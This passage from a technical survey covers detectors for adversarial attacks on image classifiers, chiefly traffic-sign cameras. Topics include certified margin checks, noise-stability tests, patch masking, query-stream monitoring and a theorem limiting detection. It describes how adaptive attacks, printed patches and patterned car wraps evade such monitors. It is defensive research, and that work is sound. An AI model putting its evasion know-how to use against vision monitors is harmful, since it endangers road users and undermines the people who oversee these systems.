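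On a small handwritten-digit network, correctly labelled images had an average radius of 5.8 grey levels, compared with 1.4 for ordinary errors. The average was 1.7 or 2.3 for FGSM, depending on its strength, and 0.5 for CW. CW's average is lower because it stops just past the boundary, while FGSM's single step often goes further. These averages cover only ten images of each kind.

Liu and colleagues ran a larger test on a convolutional digit network, with 100 images of each kind. They rejected every image with a radius below about 2.6 grey levels. This caught 95% of the stronger FGSM images, all the other adversarial images and 75% of the ordinary errors, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But on a CIFAR-10 network that was only 73.7% accurate, the radii of FGSM images were almost indistinguishable from those of correctly labelled images.

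Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, avoid the verifier by using the margin, the lead of the top score over the runner-up. Let *q*(*x*) be the margin of the original image and *q*(*x*′) the margin of the altered one. The original favours the correct label over the wrong one by at least *q*(*x*), and the altered image favours the wrong label over the correct one by at least *q*(*x*′). The alteration must therefore change the difference between the two scores by at least *q*(*x*) + *q*(*x*′). If score differences change by at most *K* per unit of distance, the change cannot exceed *K*ε, so

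*q*(*x*′) ≤ *K*ε − *q*(*x*) ≤ *K*ε.

A monitor that flags every image with a margin of at most *K*ε catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker uses. But it also flags clean images with small margins. In the earlier example, the original stop sign had a margin of 6.1 − 2.3 = 3.8 and the altered one a margin of 2.0. With *K* = 0.4 per grey level, an attack would need at least (3.8 + 2.0) / 0.4 = 14.5 grey levels to turn the first into the second. For a budget of 15 levels, the threshold is 0.4 × 15 = 6, so the monitor flags both images.

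Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on a CIFAR-10 network built so that *K* is known. Using L2 distance on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule caught every attack at a budget of 0.1, with false alarms on 10.5% of clean images. At a budget of 0.5, false alarms rose to 58.5%.

For ordinary networks, they estimate *K* separately for each image. The detector runs its own ten-step attack on the incoming image *z*, staying within ε, and ends at an image *z*′. If *q*(*z*′) is the margin that the original label of *z* has at *z*′, the estimate is *K* = (*q*(*z*) − *q*(*z*′)) / ε. The simpler of their two detectors flags the image if *q*(*z*) + *q*(*z*′) ≤ *K*ε. Substituting the estimate reduces this to

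*q*(*z*′) ≤ 0.

The simpler detector therefore flags an image exactly when the detector's own attack can make another label score at least as high as the predicted one. Its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images on which the attack succeeds.

The other detector also moves the image towards a nearby point where the label's margin is largest, and takes the distance to that point into account. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs with two standard networks, and on CIFAR-10:

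| Network | L2 budget | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% |

These budgets are small. An L2 distance of 0.1 equals 25.5 in grey levels, enough to change about 650 of a frame's 150,528 values by one level each. Changing every value by four levels gives a distance of about 6.1, on the same scale as the 0.1. For the sign camera, even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table would mean about 3,900 false flags an hour.

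On ViT-B/16 at a budget of 0.1, the detector caught every attack tested, but its estimate of *K* was high enough to certify the result for only 63% of them. In Zhang and colleagues' own adaptive test, at most 2.8% of attacks on ImageNet images fooled the classifier and got past either detector.

Robust training helps this kind of detector because it moves clean images further from the boundary. Robustly training a VGG16 reduced the false-alarm rate at a budget of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the detection rate stayed at 99% or higher. *RAT* (2025), a study of ordinary classification errors, found that robust training enlarged the radius of both correctly and incorrectly labelled images, which made them harder to tell apart. The two results are compatible because an ordinary error can be any distance from the boundary, while an attack within the budget is always near the original image.

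### Testing whether the label is stable

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, developed a much simpler test for use in aircraft systems. DEM makes *k* copies of the image with random noise added, runs the classifier on each, and sends the image to a human expert if too few copies keep the original label. It needs no access to the network's weights or activations.

The strength of the noise is important. As Tabacof and Valle found, adversarial images can keep their wrong label under fairly strong noise, although clean images are more stable still. If the noise is too weak, both kinds of image keep their labels, and if it is too strong, both lose them. Katz and colleagues therefore try several noise strengths and every possible threshold on a set of clean and adversarial images. They choose the pair with the highest score

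*w* · (share of clean images accepted) + (1 − *w*) · (share of adversarial images flagged),

where *w* sets the relative importance of avoiding false alarms. If one setting accepts 96% of clean images and flags 80% of adversarial ones, its score at *w* = 0.5 is 0.88. Each label has its own setting, because networks are more stable on some labels than on others. Katz and colleagues report very high success in some categories, but not in all of them.

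More copies make the count more reliable. Suppose 90% of all possible noisy copies of an image keep its label. With 100 copies, the count averages 90 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so it will usually be between 84 and 96. With 1,000 copies, the standard deviation falls from 3% of the copies to about 1%, but the test takes ten times as much computation. The threshold's calibration depends on the attacks in the sample, so an attack that moves images further from the boundary may produce labels too stable for the test to flag.

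VisionGuard, a detector from 2020, replaces the random copies with one compressed copy. It saves the image as a JPEG, classifies it again and compares the two sets of softmax values. For the altered stop sign, the values for "speed limit", "stop" and "give way" were about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.01. If compression changed them to 0.28, 0.70 and 0.02, the differences would add up to 1.18. For a clean sign whose top value fell from 0.97 to 0.96, the total would be only about 0.02. This takes one extra run of the classifier, but it works only if compression disturbs the attack more than it disturbs the sign.

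Current work uses similar comparisons with larger models. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares an image with three weakly transformed views of it, which requires four runs of the image encoder. A version that uses only the original image needs less computation but cannot measure stability.

### Modelling typical images

A detector can also learn what clean images look like and flag those that seem unlikely. Gasimov (2026), in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor thesis, tested this on traffic signs. A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible function *g*, which turns clean images into points from a bell-curve distribution. The log-likelihood of an image *x* is

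log *p*(*x*) = log *p<sub>Z</sub>*(*g*(*x*)) + log |det *g*′(*x*)|.

The first term measures how typical the point *g*(*x*) is under the bell curve. The second corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*.

For a single pixel whose clean values average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a suitable function is *g*(*x*) = (*x* − 100) / 20. The log-likelihood is about −3.9 for a value of 100 and −8.4 for a value of 160. With a threshold of −8, the detector would flag only 160. A flow for whole images also learns which pixel values usually occur together, for example in neighbouring pixels.

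Gasimov trained flows on clean images from four collections of signs (German, American, Slovenian and computer-generated) and attacked six classifiers on each. The thesis reports AUROC, the chance that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Against APGD, the strongest of the three attacks, AUROC was 97% to 99% on German signs and 80% to 94% on Slovenian ones.

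The attacks could change each value by up to 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, which is more than six times the sign camera's assumed budget of four. Smaller changes disturb the picture's statistics less, so detection would probably work less well at four levels. Gasimov also lists attackers who know about the detector as a limitation.

The same experiments show why softmax confidence is a poor signal. With one classifier on computer-generated signs, a detector that flagged images with low confidence had an AUROC of 19% against PGD, because the adversarial images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones.

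In Gasimov's thesis, giving a flow the classifier's first-layer features as well as pixels improved the AUROC in 39 of the 72 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, including 30 of the 36 on American and Slovenian signs. Features from deeper layers did worse, which fits the idea that a successful attack makes these layers look normal for the wrong label. Gasimov concludes that a flow should use only pixels because internal features make detection worse, but the results do not support this as a general rule, and speed is a better reason.

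Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, treats the activations as signals and splits them into a spectrum of slow and fast variations. On CIFAR-10, the average change in this spectrum from one layer to the next was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 for both, so the two groups overlap almost completely.

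Arunan combined this measurement with others in a small detector network and trained it from three random starting points. The resulting detectors had AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so the second was no better than guessing. Removing part of the spectral analysis raised the first detector's AUROC to 95.8%. Given these results, and because the test used ordinary errors instead of attacks, the spectral signal is not yet a sound basis for a monitor.

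Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare an image's neighbours in the network's activation space with its neighbours among rounded images. Rounding moves each pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number, and a secret key determines the direction. For example, 0.38 is 38 on a scale of 100, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it becomes 0.37 or 0.41. Kaul and colleagues expect an attack to change an image's neighbours more in activation space than among the rounded images. They prove bounds on these changes under stated assumptions and train a small classifier on the mismatch between the two sets of neighbours.

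A detector can also work without the original classifier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare each image with a set of prompts. An operator could use such a detector with a commercial classifier whose internals are secret. However, the detector cannot determine whether an alteration changes the label, because it has no information about the classifier.

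### Measuring power use

Different activations make a processor do slightly different work, which can change how much power it draws. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, used this to monitor small networks on microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household devices and sensors. Their method has two stages. Before deployment, the operator:

1. puts a small resistor in the power supply line and records the voltage across it while the network processes clean inputs
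2. filters out everything except a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the processor's activity shows up
3. picks one recording per label as a template and measures how strongly the others correlate with it

At run time, the monitor records one new trace, correlates it with the template for the label the network assigned, and applies a statistical test. Suppose the correlations between clean traces and the template have an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A new trace with a correlation of 0.94 is ordinary, but one with 0.88 is seven standard deviations below the average, so the monitor flags it.

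Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers with three kinds of network, two for images and one for spoken words. Out of 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial ones and raised no false alarms. The reported detection rate of 99.984% implies that about 250,000 of the inputs were adversarial and 68,000 were clean. With that many clean inputs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 / 68,000, or 0.004%. At that rate, AdvScan would raise up to five false alarms an hour on the sign camera, fewer than any other detector in this section.

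The method may not work on a car's main computer, which runs many programs at once. The templates are specific to one device and one model, and the operator has to record them again after a model update or as the hardware ages. In Paul and Zuzak's own test, an attacker who knew the detector failed to evade it, but the search was limited.

### Running time per frame

The sign camera has 33 milliseconds for each frame. Activation boxes easily fit within that limit, because a lookup with 512 neurons and ten boxes takes at most 10,240 comparisons. The other detectors' running times vary widely.

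| Detector | Added time per image | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, exact verifier | 11 s per call | Network of about 100 neurons, desktop computer |
| Liu and colleagues, approximate verifier | 0.24 s per call | Same network |
| Zhang and colleagues, simpler detector | 0.19 s | ImageNet images, V100 graphics processor |
| Zhang and colleagues, other detector | 0.42 s | Same |
| Gasimov, pixels only | 0.3 ms | American traffic signs, graphics processor |
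| Gasimov, pixels and first-layer features | 3 to 22 ms | Same |
| *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* | 9.1 ms | Batches of 64, RTX 3090 graphics processor |
| Paul and Zuzak | 1.6 ms | Microcontroller |

A monitor with a fixed threshold needs only one verifier call per image, because it does not have to find the exact radius. Even for a tiny network, that one call is still too slow. Zhang and colleagues' detectors work with full-sized networks, but the simpler one takes nearly six camera frames to run.

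Some of the faster times would not apply directly to the camera. A flow's computation grows with the number of pixels, so larger frames would take longer than 0.3 milliseconds. The CLIP detector's time is an average over batches of 64 images, which the camera takes more than two seconds to collect, so an operator would have to measure the detector's time on a single frame.

DEM's running time depends on the classifier. If the classifier takes 0.6 milliseconds per image, running it on 100 noisy copies one after another takes 60 milliseconds, although a graphics processor can process many copies at once.

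### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images and labelling them correctly are closely related tasks. Many researchers had turned to detectors because detection seemed easier. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε.

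The theorem states that if a detector is robust at distance ε on a certain share of images, there is a classifier without a reject option that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. Tramèr shows how to build it:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it does not reject, and return that image's label.
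3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This works for any altered image *x*′ that is at most ε/2 from a clean image *x* on which the detector is robust. If the detector labels *x*′, the label is correct because *x*′ is within ε of *x*. If it rejects *x*′, the search always finds an image, since the detector accepts *x* and *x* is within ε/2 of *x*′, so step 3 is never needed. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so its label is also correct.

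Suppose images lie along a line, with a clean stop sign at 0. The detector returns "stop" up to 2, rejects everything between 2 and 9, and returns "speed limit" from 9 onwards, so it is robust at distance 8. If an attacker moves the sign to 4, the detector rejects it, but the new classifier searches from 0 to 8 and finds only the label "stop". If the attacker moves it to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and could return "speed limit". The new classifier's guarantee therefore ends at 4, half of the detector's distance.

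Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The new classifier is far too slow to use. For a detector that is robust at eight grey levels, step 2 has to search every image within four levels of the input, which is roughly 10<sup>143,640</sup> images for a single camera frame. However, the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that this matters because the robustness of current classifiers seems to depend more on data than on computing power.

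Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at distance ε on at least the same share of images. The detector rejects every image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. This is essentially the robustness check that Liu and colleagues run, and it has the same drawback of rejecting clean images that are too close to a boundary.

### Using the theorem to check detectors

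The theorem does not prove that good detectors are impossible. It shows that a detector that works against all attacks would also be a breakthrough in classification, and researchers can compare its results with those of existing classifiers. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy as at least

1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate on clean images).

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and a clean error rate of 5% for attacks up to an L2 distance of 4. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. That implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks, and many published detectors later failed against adaptive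 attackers.

AdvScan caught nearly every attack on CIFAR-10 images, including some that could change each pixel value by up to 25.5 grey levels, and raised no false alarms. If this held for all attacks of that size, there would be a classifier that lost almost no accuracy under attacks of up to 12.75 levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 59% accuracy at 10 levels. AdvScan's results are therefore much more believable for the attacks tested than for all possible attacks.

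Zhang and colleagues' results imply a classifier well within what was already possible. For the robustly trained CIFAR-10 network, false alarms on 32.2% of clean images keep the estimated robust accuracy below 68% at an L2 distance of 0.5, which corresponds to a distance of 0.25 for a classifier. Tramèr lists a classifier that reaches 66% at 0.85.

However, passing the check is not evidence that a detector is robust. The trapdoor signatures described earlier imply about 76% at four grey levels on CIFAR-10, just below the best classifier's 79%, but adaptive attacks broke the basic version of the method. The check also requires a false-alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so it doesn't work for studies that report only AUROC.

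### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows a detector to work at twice the distance of a classifier. Results for methods with proofs match this, and they do not depend on the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr found a classifier with a proved robust accuracy of 39% at four grey levels and a detector with 37% at eight. A practical detector could also exist where the matching classifier is too slow to run, though Tramèr knew of no way to make classifiers more robust with extra computation.

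The theorem applies only to detectors that handle every alteration within ε, so it doesn't cover detectors for fixed, known attacks. A detector that catches 99% of PGD images and nothing else does not imply that a new classifier exists. It can still be useful, since many attackers may use public tools without knowing about the monitor, but the operator should treat its detection rate as a result for those tools only.

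The theorem also requires a proper distance, in which the direct route between two images is never longer than a detour through a third. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not satisfy this. Two patches of 5 × 5 pixels in opposite corners of a frame each have a size of 25, so adding them one at a time covers a distance of 50. But the smallest rectangle that covers both is the whole frame of 50,176 pixels. Tramèr's result therefore does not limit how well a detector could recognise stickers on a traffic sign.

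## Patches and physical attacks in camera streams

The region stores and most of the detectors described so far look for altered pixels. An attacker who targets the sign camera usually cannot access its pixels and has to alter the scene instead, for example by sticking a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, on a sign. The attacker can choose any colours inside the patch, so a perturbation budget of four grey levels no longer describes the attack. Studies limit the patch's size instead. A patch that covers 2.4% of a 224 × 224 frame measures about 35 × 35 pixels.

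### One printed pattern, many pictures

At 50 km/h, a car moves about 46 centimetres between frames of a camera recording 30 frames per second. As the car approaches a stop sign from 40 metres to 10, the camera takes about 65 pictures. A patch on the sign might grow from 10 pixels across to 40 over that distance, and its angle and brightness change too. The next car's camera will take different pictures. Stored pixel regions and patch preimages are each tied to one photograph, so they will miss almost all of these pictures.

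Attackers can also manipulate lighting. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys studies in which shadows, reflected sunlight and electronic displays misled vehicle cameras. In one, a classifier misclassified a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Shadows and glare also fall on signs in normal driving, so a monitor cannot treat all unusual lighting as an attack.

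### Storing the pattern instead of the photograph

A store of known patterns can still be useful if the monitor searches the whole frame for the patterns themselves. Matching pixels directly takes a lot of computation, because the monitor has to try different sizes and angles. A pattern of 16 × 16 pixels fits into a frame in 209 × 209 = 43,681 positions, and each comparison takes 768 multiplications. Trying 25 versions of about that size takes roughly 840 million multiplications per frame for each stored pattern. The monitor can instead compare embeddings of parts of the frame with those of the stored patterns, using a network whose embeddings change little with size, angle and light.

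A check for one known type of attack can be simpler. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents one for a near-infrared display on a traffic sign. The check marks every pixel whose red, green and blue values are all close to 255, joins neighbouring marked pixels into groups, discards small groups and tests the remaining groups. Across more than 180,000 images, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.03%. The detection rate was 89% and 99% in two night-time tests, but as low as 55% in others.

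Patterns that nobody has stored are harder to recognise. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) tested NAPGuard, an object detector trained to find only patches, on ImageNet photographs with newly generated patches. It correctly classified about 70% of the images as clean or attacked when attacks used one patch, and 89% when they used four. More training examples might help, but *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes a lack of patch datasets as a significant obstacle to better defences.

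### Covering the area that decides the label

A patch has to outweigh the rest of the picture, so the wrong label depends on a small area. A monitor can look for that area, cover it and check whether the label survives. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, developed a detector called TaintRadar that does this in five steps:

1. Run the classifier and record the label.
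2. Work backwards from the scores to the last convolutional layer to find the area that most favours this label over the others.
3. Cover that area with random noise, run the classifier again, and list the nine labels whose scores rise most.
4. For each of the nine labels, find the area that was holding its score down. Keep only the part that all nine areas share.
5. Cover the shared part, run the classifier a third time, and flag the image if the original label has dropped by more than two places in the ranking.

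Steps 3 and 4 reduce false alarms. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the area that favours "cat" may include most of the animal, so covering it would change the label even without an attack. But the ears may suppress some rival labels and the tail others, so the areas that suppress different rivals overlap only slightly. A patch tends to suppress many rivals from the same place.

Li and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The classifier labelled 598 of the 600 frames with the patch as "toaster". TaintRadar flagged 530 of those 598 frames (88.63%) and one of the 600 frames without the patch. However, the video showed only one kind of object, and on 400 varied ImageNet photographs the false-alarm rate was 6.25%. On the sign camera, that rate would produce 6,750 false flags an hour. In two tests with adaptive attackers, the detection rates were 92% and 68%.

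The check takes two extra runs of the classifier and ten backward passes, which added about 79 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics processor. That delay is longer than two camera frames, although Li and colleagues say moving more of the work to the graphics processor would reduce it.

### Masks with a guarantee

A monitor can also mask every part of the frame in turn, without first locating the patch. The operator chooses the masks so that any patch of the assumed size fits completely under at least one. For a 35 × 35 pixel patch on the sign camera, a 6 × 6 grid of overlapping 66 × 66 pixel masks is enough.

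*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic detection rule, which raises a warning if any single mask changes the frame's label. Suppose a clean stop sign keeps the label "stop" under all 36 masks, and a patch changes its label to "speed limit". One of the masks covers the whole patch. With that mask applied, the attacked and clean frames are identical, so the classifier returns "stop". This differs from "speed limit", so the monitor raises a warning whatever the patch looks like.

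This guarantee applies only to clean images that keep their label under every mask, and many images of traffic signs do not. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a normally trained network that classified 97.9% of unmasked signs correctly. A single mask over the centre hid the digits or symbol and raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. The detection rule would therefore raise false alarms on more than half of the signs. TaintRadar could also raise false alarms on speed-limit signs, because their digits are a small area that legitimately decides the label.

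Saxena and colleagues worked with PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022 that tries to recover the correct label. If the labels under single masks disagree, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to each frame whose label is in the minority. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it, because the first mask was probably hiding a patch. PatchCleanser is certain to return the correct label for any clean image that keeps that label under each mask alone and each pair of masks, a total of 666 combinations for 36 masks.

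With a normally trained ResNet-50, only 4.8% of the signs met this condition. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre, and the share rose to 60.0%. Accuracy on signs with adversarial patches rose from 74.6% to 85.7%. Accuracy on ordinary signs was 93.7% with the defence and the new training, compared with 99.2% for the normal network with no defence. All the patches were digital, and none was designed to defeat the defence, although the certificates cover any patch of the assumed size.

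Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round of masking in which several masks cover each possible patch position. On ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, they report certified results for 75.5% of images, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. They say their method is much faster because its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. But it can need many more masks than PatchCleanser. By their formula, covering every position of a 32 × 32 patch six times with masks of 48 × 48 pixels takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Larger masks reduce the number but hide more of the picture, and in their tests certified accuracy fell from about 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks.

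PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image, but a frame reaching a monitor may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a clean image qualifies for the usual certificate, no patched version that changes its label can also qualify. Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once and can certify the recovered label of a frame that already contains a patch. It did so for 35.1% of ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

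The table shows how many runs each method would take, assuming 0.6 milliseconds per run and no parallel processing. The count for MRCert includes every combination of up to four masks from a set of 36.

| Method | Extra classifier runs per frame | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from single masks | 36 | 22 ms |
| PatchCleanser | 36 to 666 | 22 to 400 ms |
| Lyu and colleagues, 48-pixel masks | 1,176 | 706 ms |
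| Zhou and colleagues, 36 masks | up to 66,711 | up to 40 s |

Only the single-mask warning is fast enough to finish before the next camera frame arrives. An operator could run it on every frame and run label recovery only on frames that trigger the warning, provided the network has learned to classify partly covered signs.

### Detecting patches without extra model runs

SpaNN, a detector from Byrd Victorica and colleagues, uses activations that the classifier has already computed. It adds up the first convolutional layer's outputs to make one map of activity. At each of 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the map's maximum, it marks the neurons above the threshold and groups adjacent ones into clusters. A patch usually produces a dense cluster, so the number and spread of clusters change differently than in a clean image as the threshold rises. A small network uses these changes to score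 the image.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues report that their detector, SpaNN, reached 96.7% accuracy on ImageNet for successful attacks with one patch and 97.3% for those with four, although they trained it only on single patches. Themis, an older method that covers suspicious areas and checks whether the label changes, reached 97.7% with one patch but 57.8% with four. These figures combine clean and attacked images. With equal numbers of each, 96.7% accuracy could mean a false-alarm rate as high as 6.6%. In another test, adaptive attackers lowered SpaNN's detection rate, but their patches also became less effective.

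*PatchBlock* (2026) describes a defence for small devices that finds and suppresses image areas with unusual statistics. It recovered up to 77% of a model's accuracy under strong patch attacks. Such detectors could mistake a colourful sticker or a splash of mud for an attack, because they look for unusual areas rather than a changed label. Covering the area and rerunning the classifier would rule out many of these false alarms, since a harmless sticker at the edge of a sign rarely decides the label, but this check would not help if mud covered a digit.

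### Comparing successive frames

A camera stream also provides several views of the same object, so a monitor can track the object from frame to frame and check whether its label, or the set of objects in view, changes abruptly.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) compares an object detector's current output with its output half a second earlier. The average squared difference was 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when a patch had appeared between them. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the pixels most responsible, covers them and runs the object detector again. Mu tested it by pasting moving patches into 100 dashcam videos. For large patches, the check detected 95% of the attacked frames, and 83% of the frames it flagged were attacked. Together with the reported accuracy of 88%, these figures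 imply a false-alarm rate of about 19%. For smaller patches, the check detected only 52% of the attacked frames.

The comparison is fast. The system processed 56 frames a second on clean video, down from 63 without the defence. On attacked video, the extra steps reduced the rate to 20, too slow for a camera that delivers 30.

Labels also change without an attack. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested three sign-recognition systems on still images and on the full videos the images came from. A standard detection score fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on the videos, which included frames with severe glare or blur that the image collection had left out. They also built a system that tracks each sign and takes the most common label from its last five observations. Once a label appears often enough and with high enough confidence, the system keeps it until there is strong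 evidence for another. This added 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame and raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%.

Smoothing labels by a vote can hide the changes a monitor is meant to detect, so the monitor should use the labels from before the vote. It should also allow for some flicker from rain, headlights and passing vehicles. Li and colleagues suggest judging five successive frames together to improve detection.

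A successful patch may not make the label change between frames. The banana video received the same wrong label in 598 of 600 frames, so a check for changing labels would have found almost nothing. The check is more useful when a patch works only from some distances or angles.

Wang and colleagues found that many commercial systems commonly store a sign's type and location until the car has passed it, while ordinary object tracking drops it within about three seconds. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed every time the system could detect it. Under this stricter measure, some attacks with earlier success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time. An attacker who wants the system to detect a false sign, however, needs to succeed only once. If the monitor flags a false sign after the system has stored it, the monitor must also remove the sign from memory.

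### Comparing the camera with a map or another sensor

An object's movement can provide evidence about its label. Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built a monitor called PercepGuard around this idea:

1. The car's vision system assigns a label to an object and draws a box around it in each frame.
2. A second network predicts a label from the sequence of boxes alone, using their position, height and width.
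3. The monitor raises an alarm if the two labels differ.

A car that the vision system labels "person" still has a wide bounding box and moves like a car. PercepGuard, which checks for such mismatches, caught up to 99% of attacks by attackers unaware of it, with false alarms in at most 5% of cases. Against adaptive attackers, the detection rate fell to 85.6%. Man and colleagues then added two measurements from other sensors, the speed of the car carrying the camera and the object's speed relative to that car. In simulation, this raised the rate to 99%. In real-world tests with patches shown on a screen or by a projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. PercepGuard needs no extra runs of the main model, only a small network that processes the boxes.

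Movement is less useful for telling signs apart, because stop signs and speed-limit signs both stand still, but it could still reveal that a sign is only a picture on the back of a moving lorry. Laser and radar sensors can help confirm that there is a solid object at the roadside, but they cannot reliably read the number on a sign.

A map is better suited to checking the camera's speed-limit readings. The monitor looks up the limit for the car's position and direction of travel, and flags the frame if the camera's reading differs. This check requires no model runs, but roadworks, a recently changed limit or a position error that puts the car on a parallel road would cause false alarms. The camera can correctly read a temporary limit that the map lacks, so the monitor should not simply replace the camera's reading with the map's.

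A monitor can also compare views from several cameras. *AD²* (2026) proposes a detector that learns how three overlapping camera views and successive frames normally agree, which can reveal interference with one camera. A patch on a real sign is harder to catch this way because it appears in every camera's view.

### Field findings from 2026

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports a weakness in stereo vision, which estimates distance from two side-by-side cameras. Repeated patterns made objects appear closer or farther away than they were. In a driving test, part of a vehicle appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the weakness across multiple sensors, algorithms and AI models, and say ordinary objects such as fences can also cause it.

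The tests were run in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility, so they do not show how often cars on public roads make this mistake. They concern errors in distance, not labels, but a monitor that uses stereo depth to check the camera's labels could be affected by the same error. The University of Florida team also developed defences, including a software change that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing the wrong depth.

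The other case involved Flock, a company whose roadside cameras read licence plates. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the security researcher Bill Swearingen worked with Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drive it past a Flock camera in August. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern was effective, but Donut Media had not yet released its video, so the public evidence at that point was his own account of one car and one camera.

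Swearingen also said that his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tested, including software used in systems associated with Flock. This result does not show how often the patterns would defeat the complete commercial products. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, most attacks developed on public models had no effect on commercial sign-recognition systems.

The pattern is meant to stop software from recognising the car, so a monitor may have no label to check. The camera still records, so its operator could run slower detectors on the footage afterwards, whereas a moving car has to react before it reaches the sign.

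## Watching the query stream for attacks in preparation

Most of the monitors described so far check an image after an attacker has finished preparing it. An attacker who can reach a model only through an online service usually has to prepare the image by querying that service, where a stateful monitor can detect the attempt. Suppose the carmaker also runs its sign classifier as a web API, where fleet operators upload dashcam pictures and get labels back.

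An attacker with the model's weights can compute in one pass through the network how each of the 150,528 values in an image affects the scores. An attacker with only API access learns the result for one image per query. Testing the values one at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single step, so attacks try random combinations of small changes and repeat this after every step. If the service returns labels without scores, the attacker learns even less per query, because most small changes don't affect the label. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports two attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, one needing about 14,700 queries on average and the other about 325,000.

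These queries resemble each other far more than ordinary queries do. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that the L2 distance between consecutive queries in attacks on an ImageNet classifier was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between random pairs of benign images. A stateful monitor can therefore look for queries suspiciously close to earlier ones. Unlike Clemont, which searches past inputs for close images with conflicting labels, it can flag a close pair even if both images got the same label.

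### How Blacklight fingerprints a query

Comparing whole images is too slow for a busy service. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one 224 × 224 image with a million earlier ones, using five processor threads. Their monitor, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Divide each pixel value by 50 and round down, so that 0 to 49 becomes 0, 50 to 99 becomes 1, and so on. This step is called quantisation.
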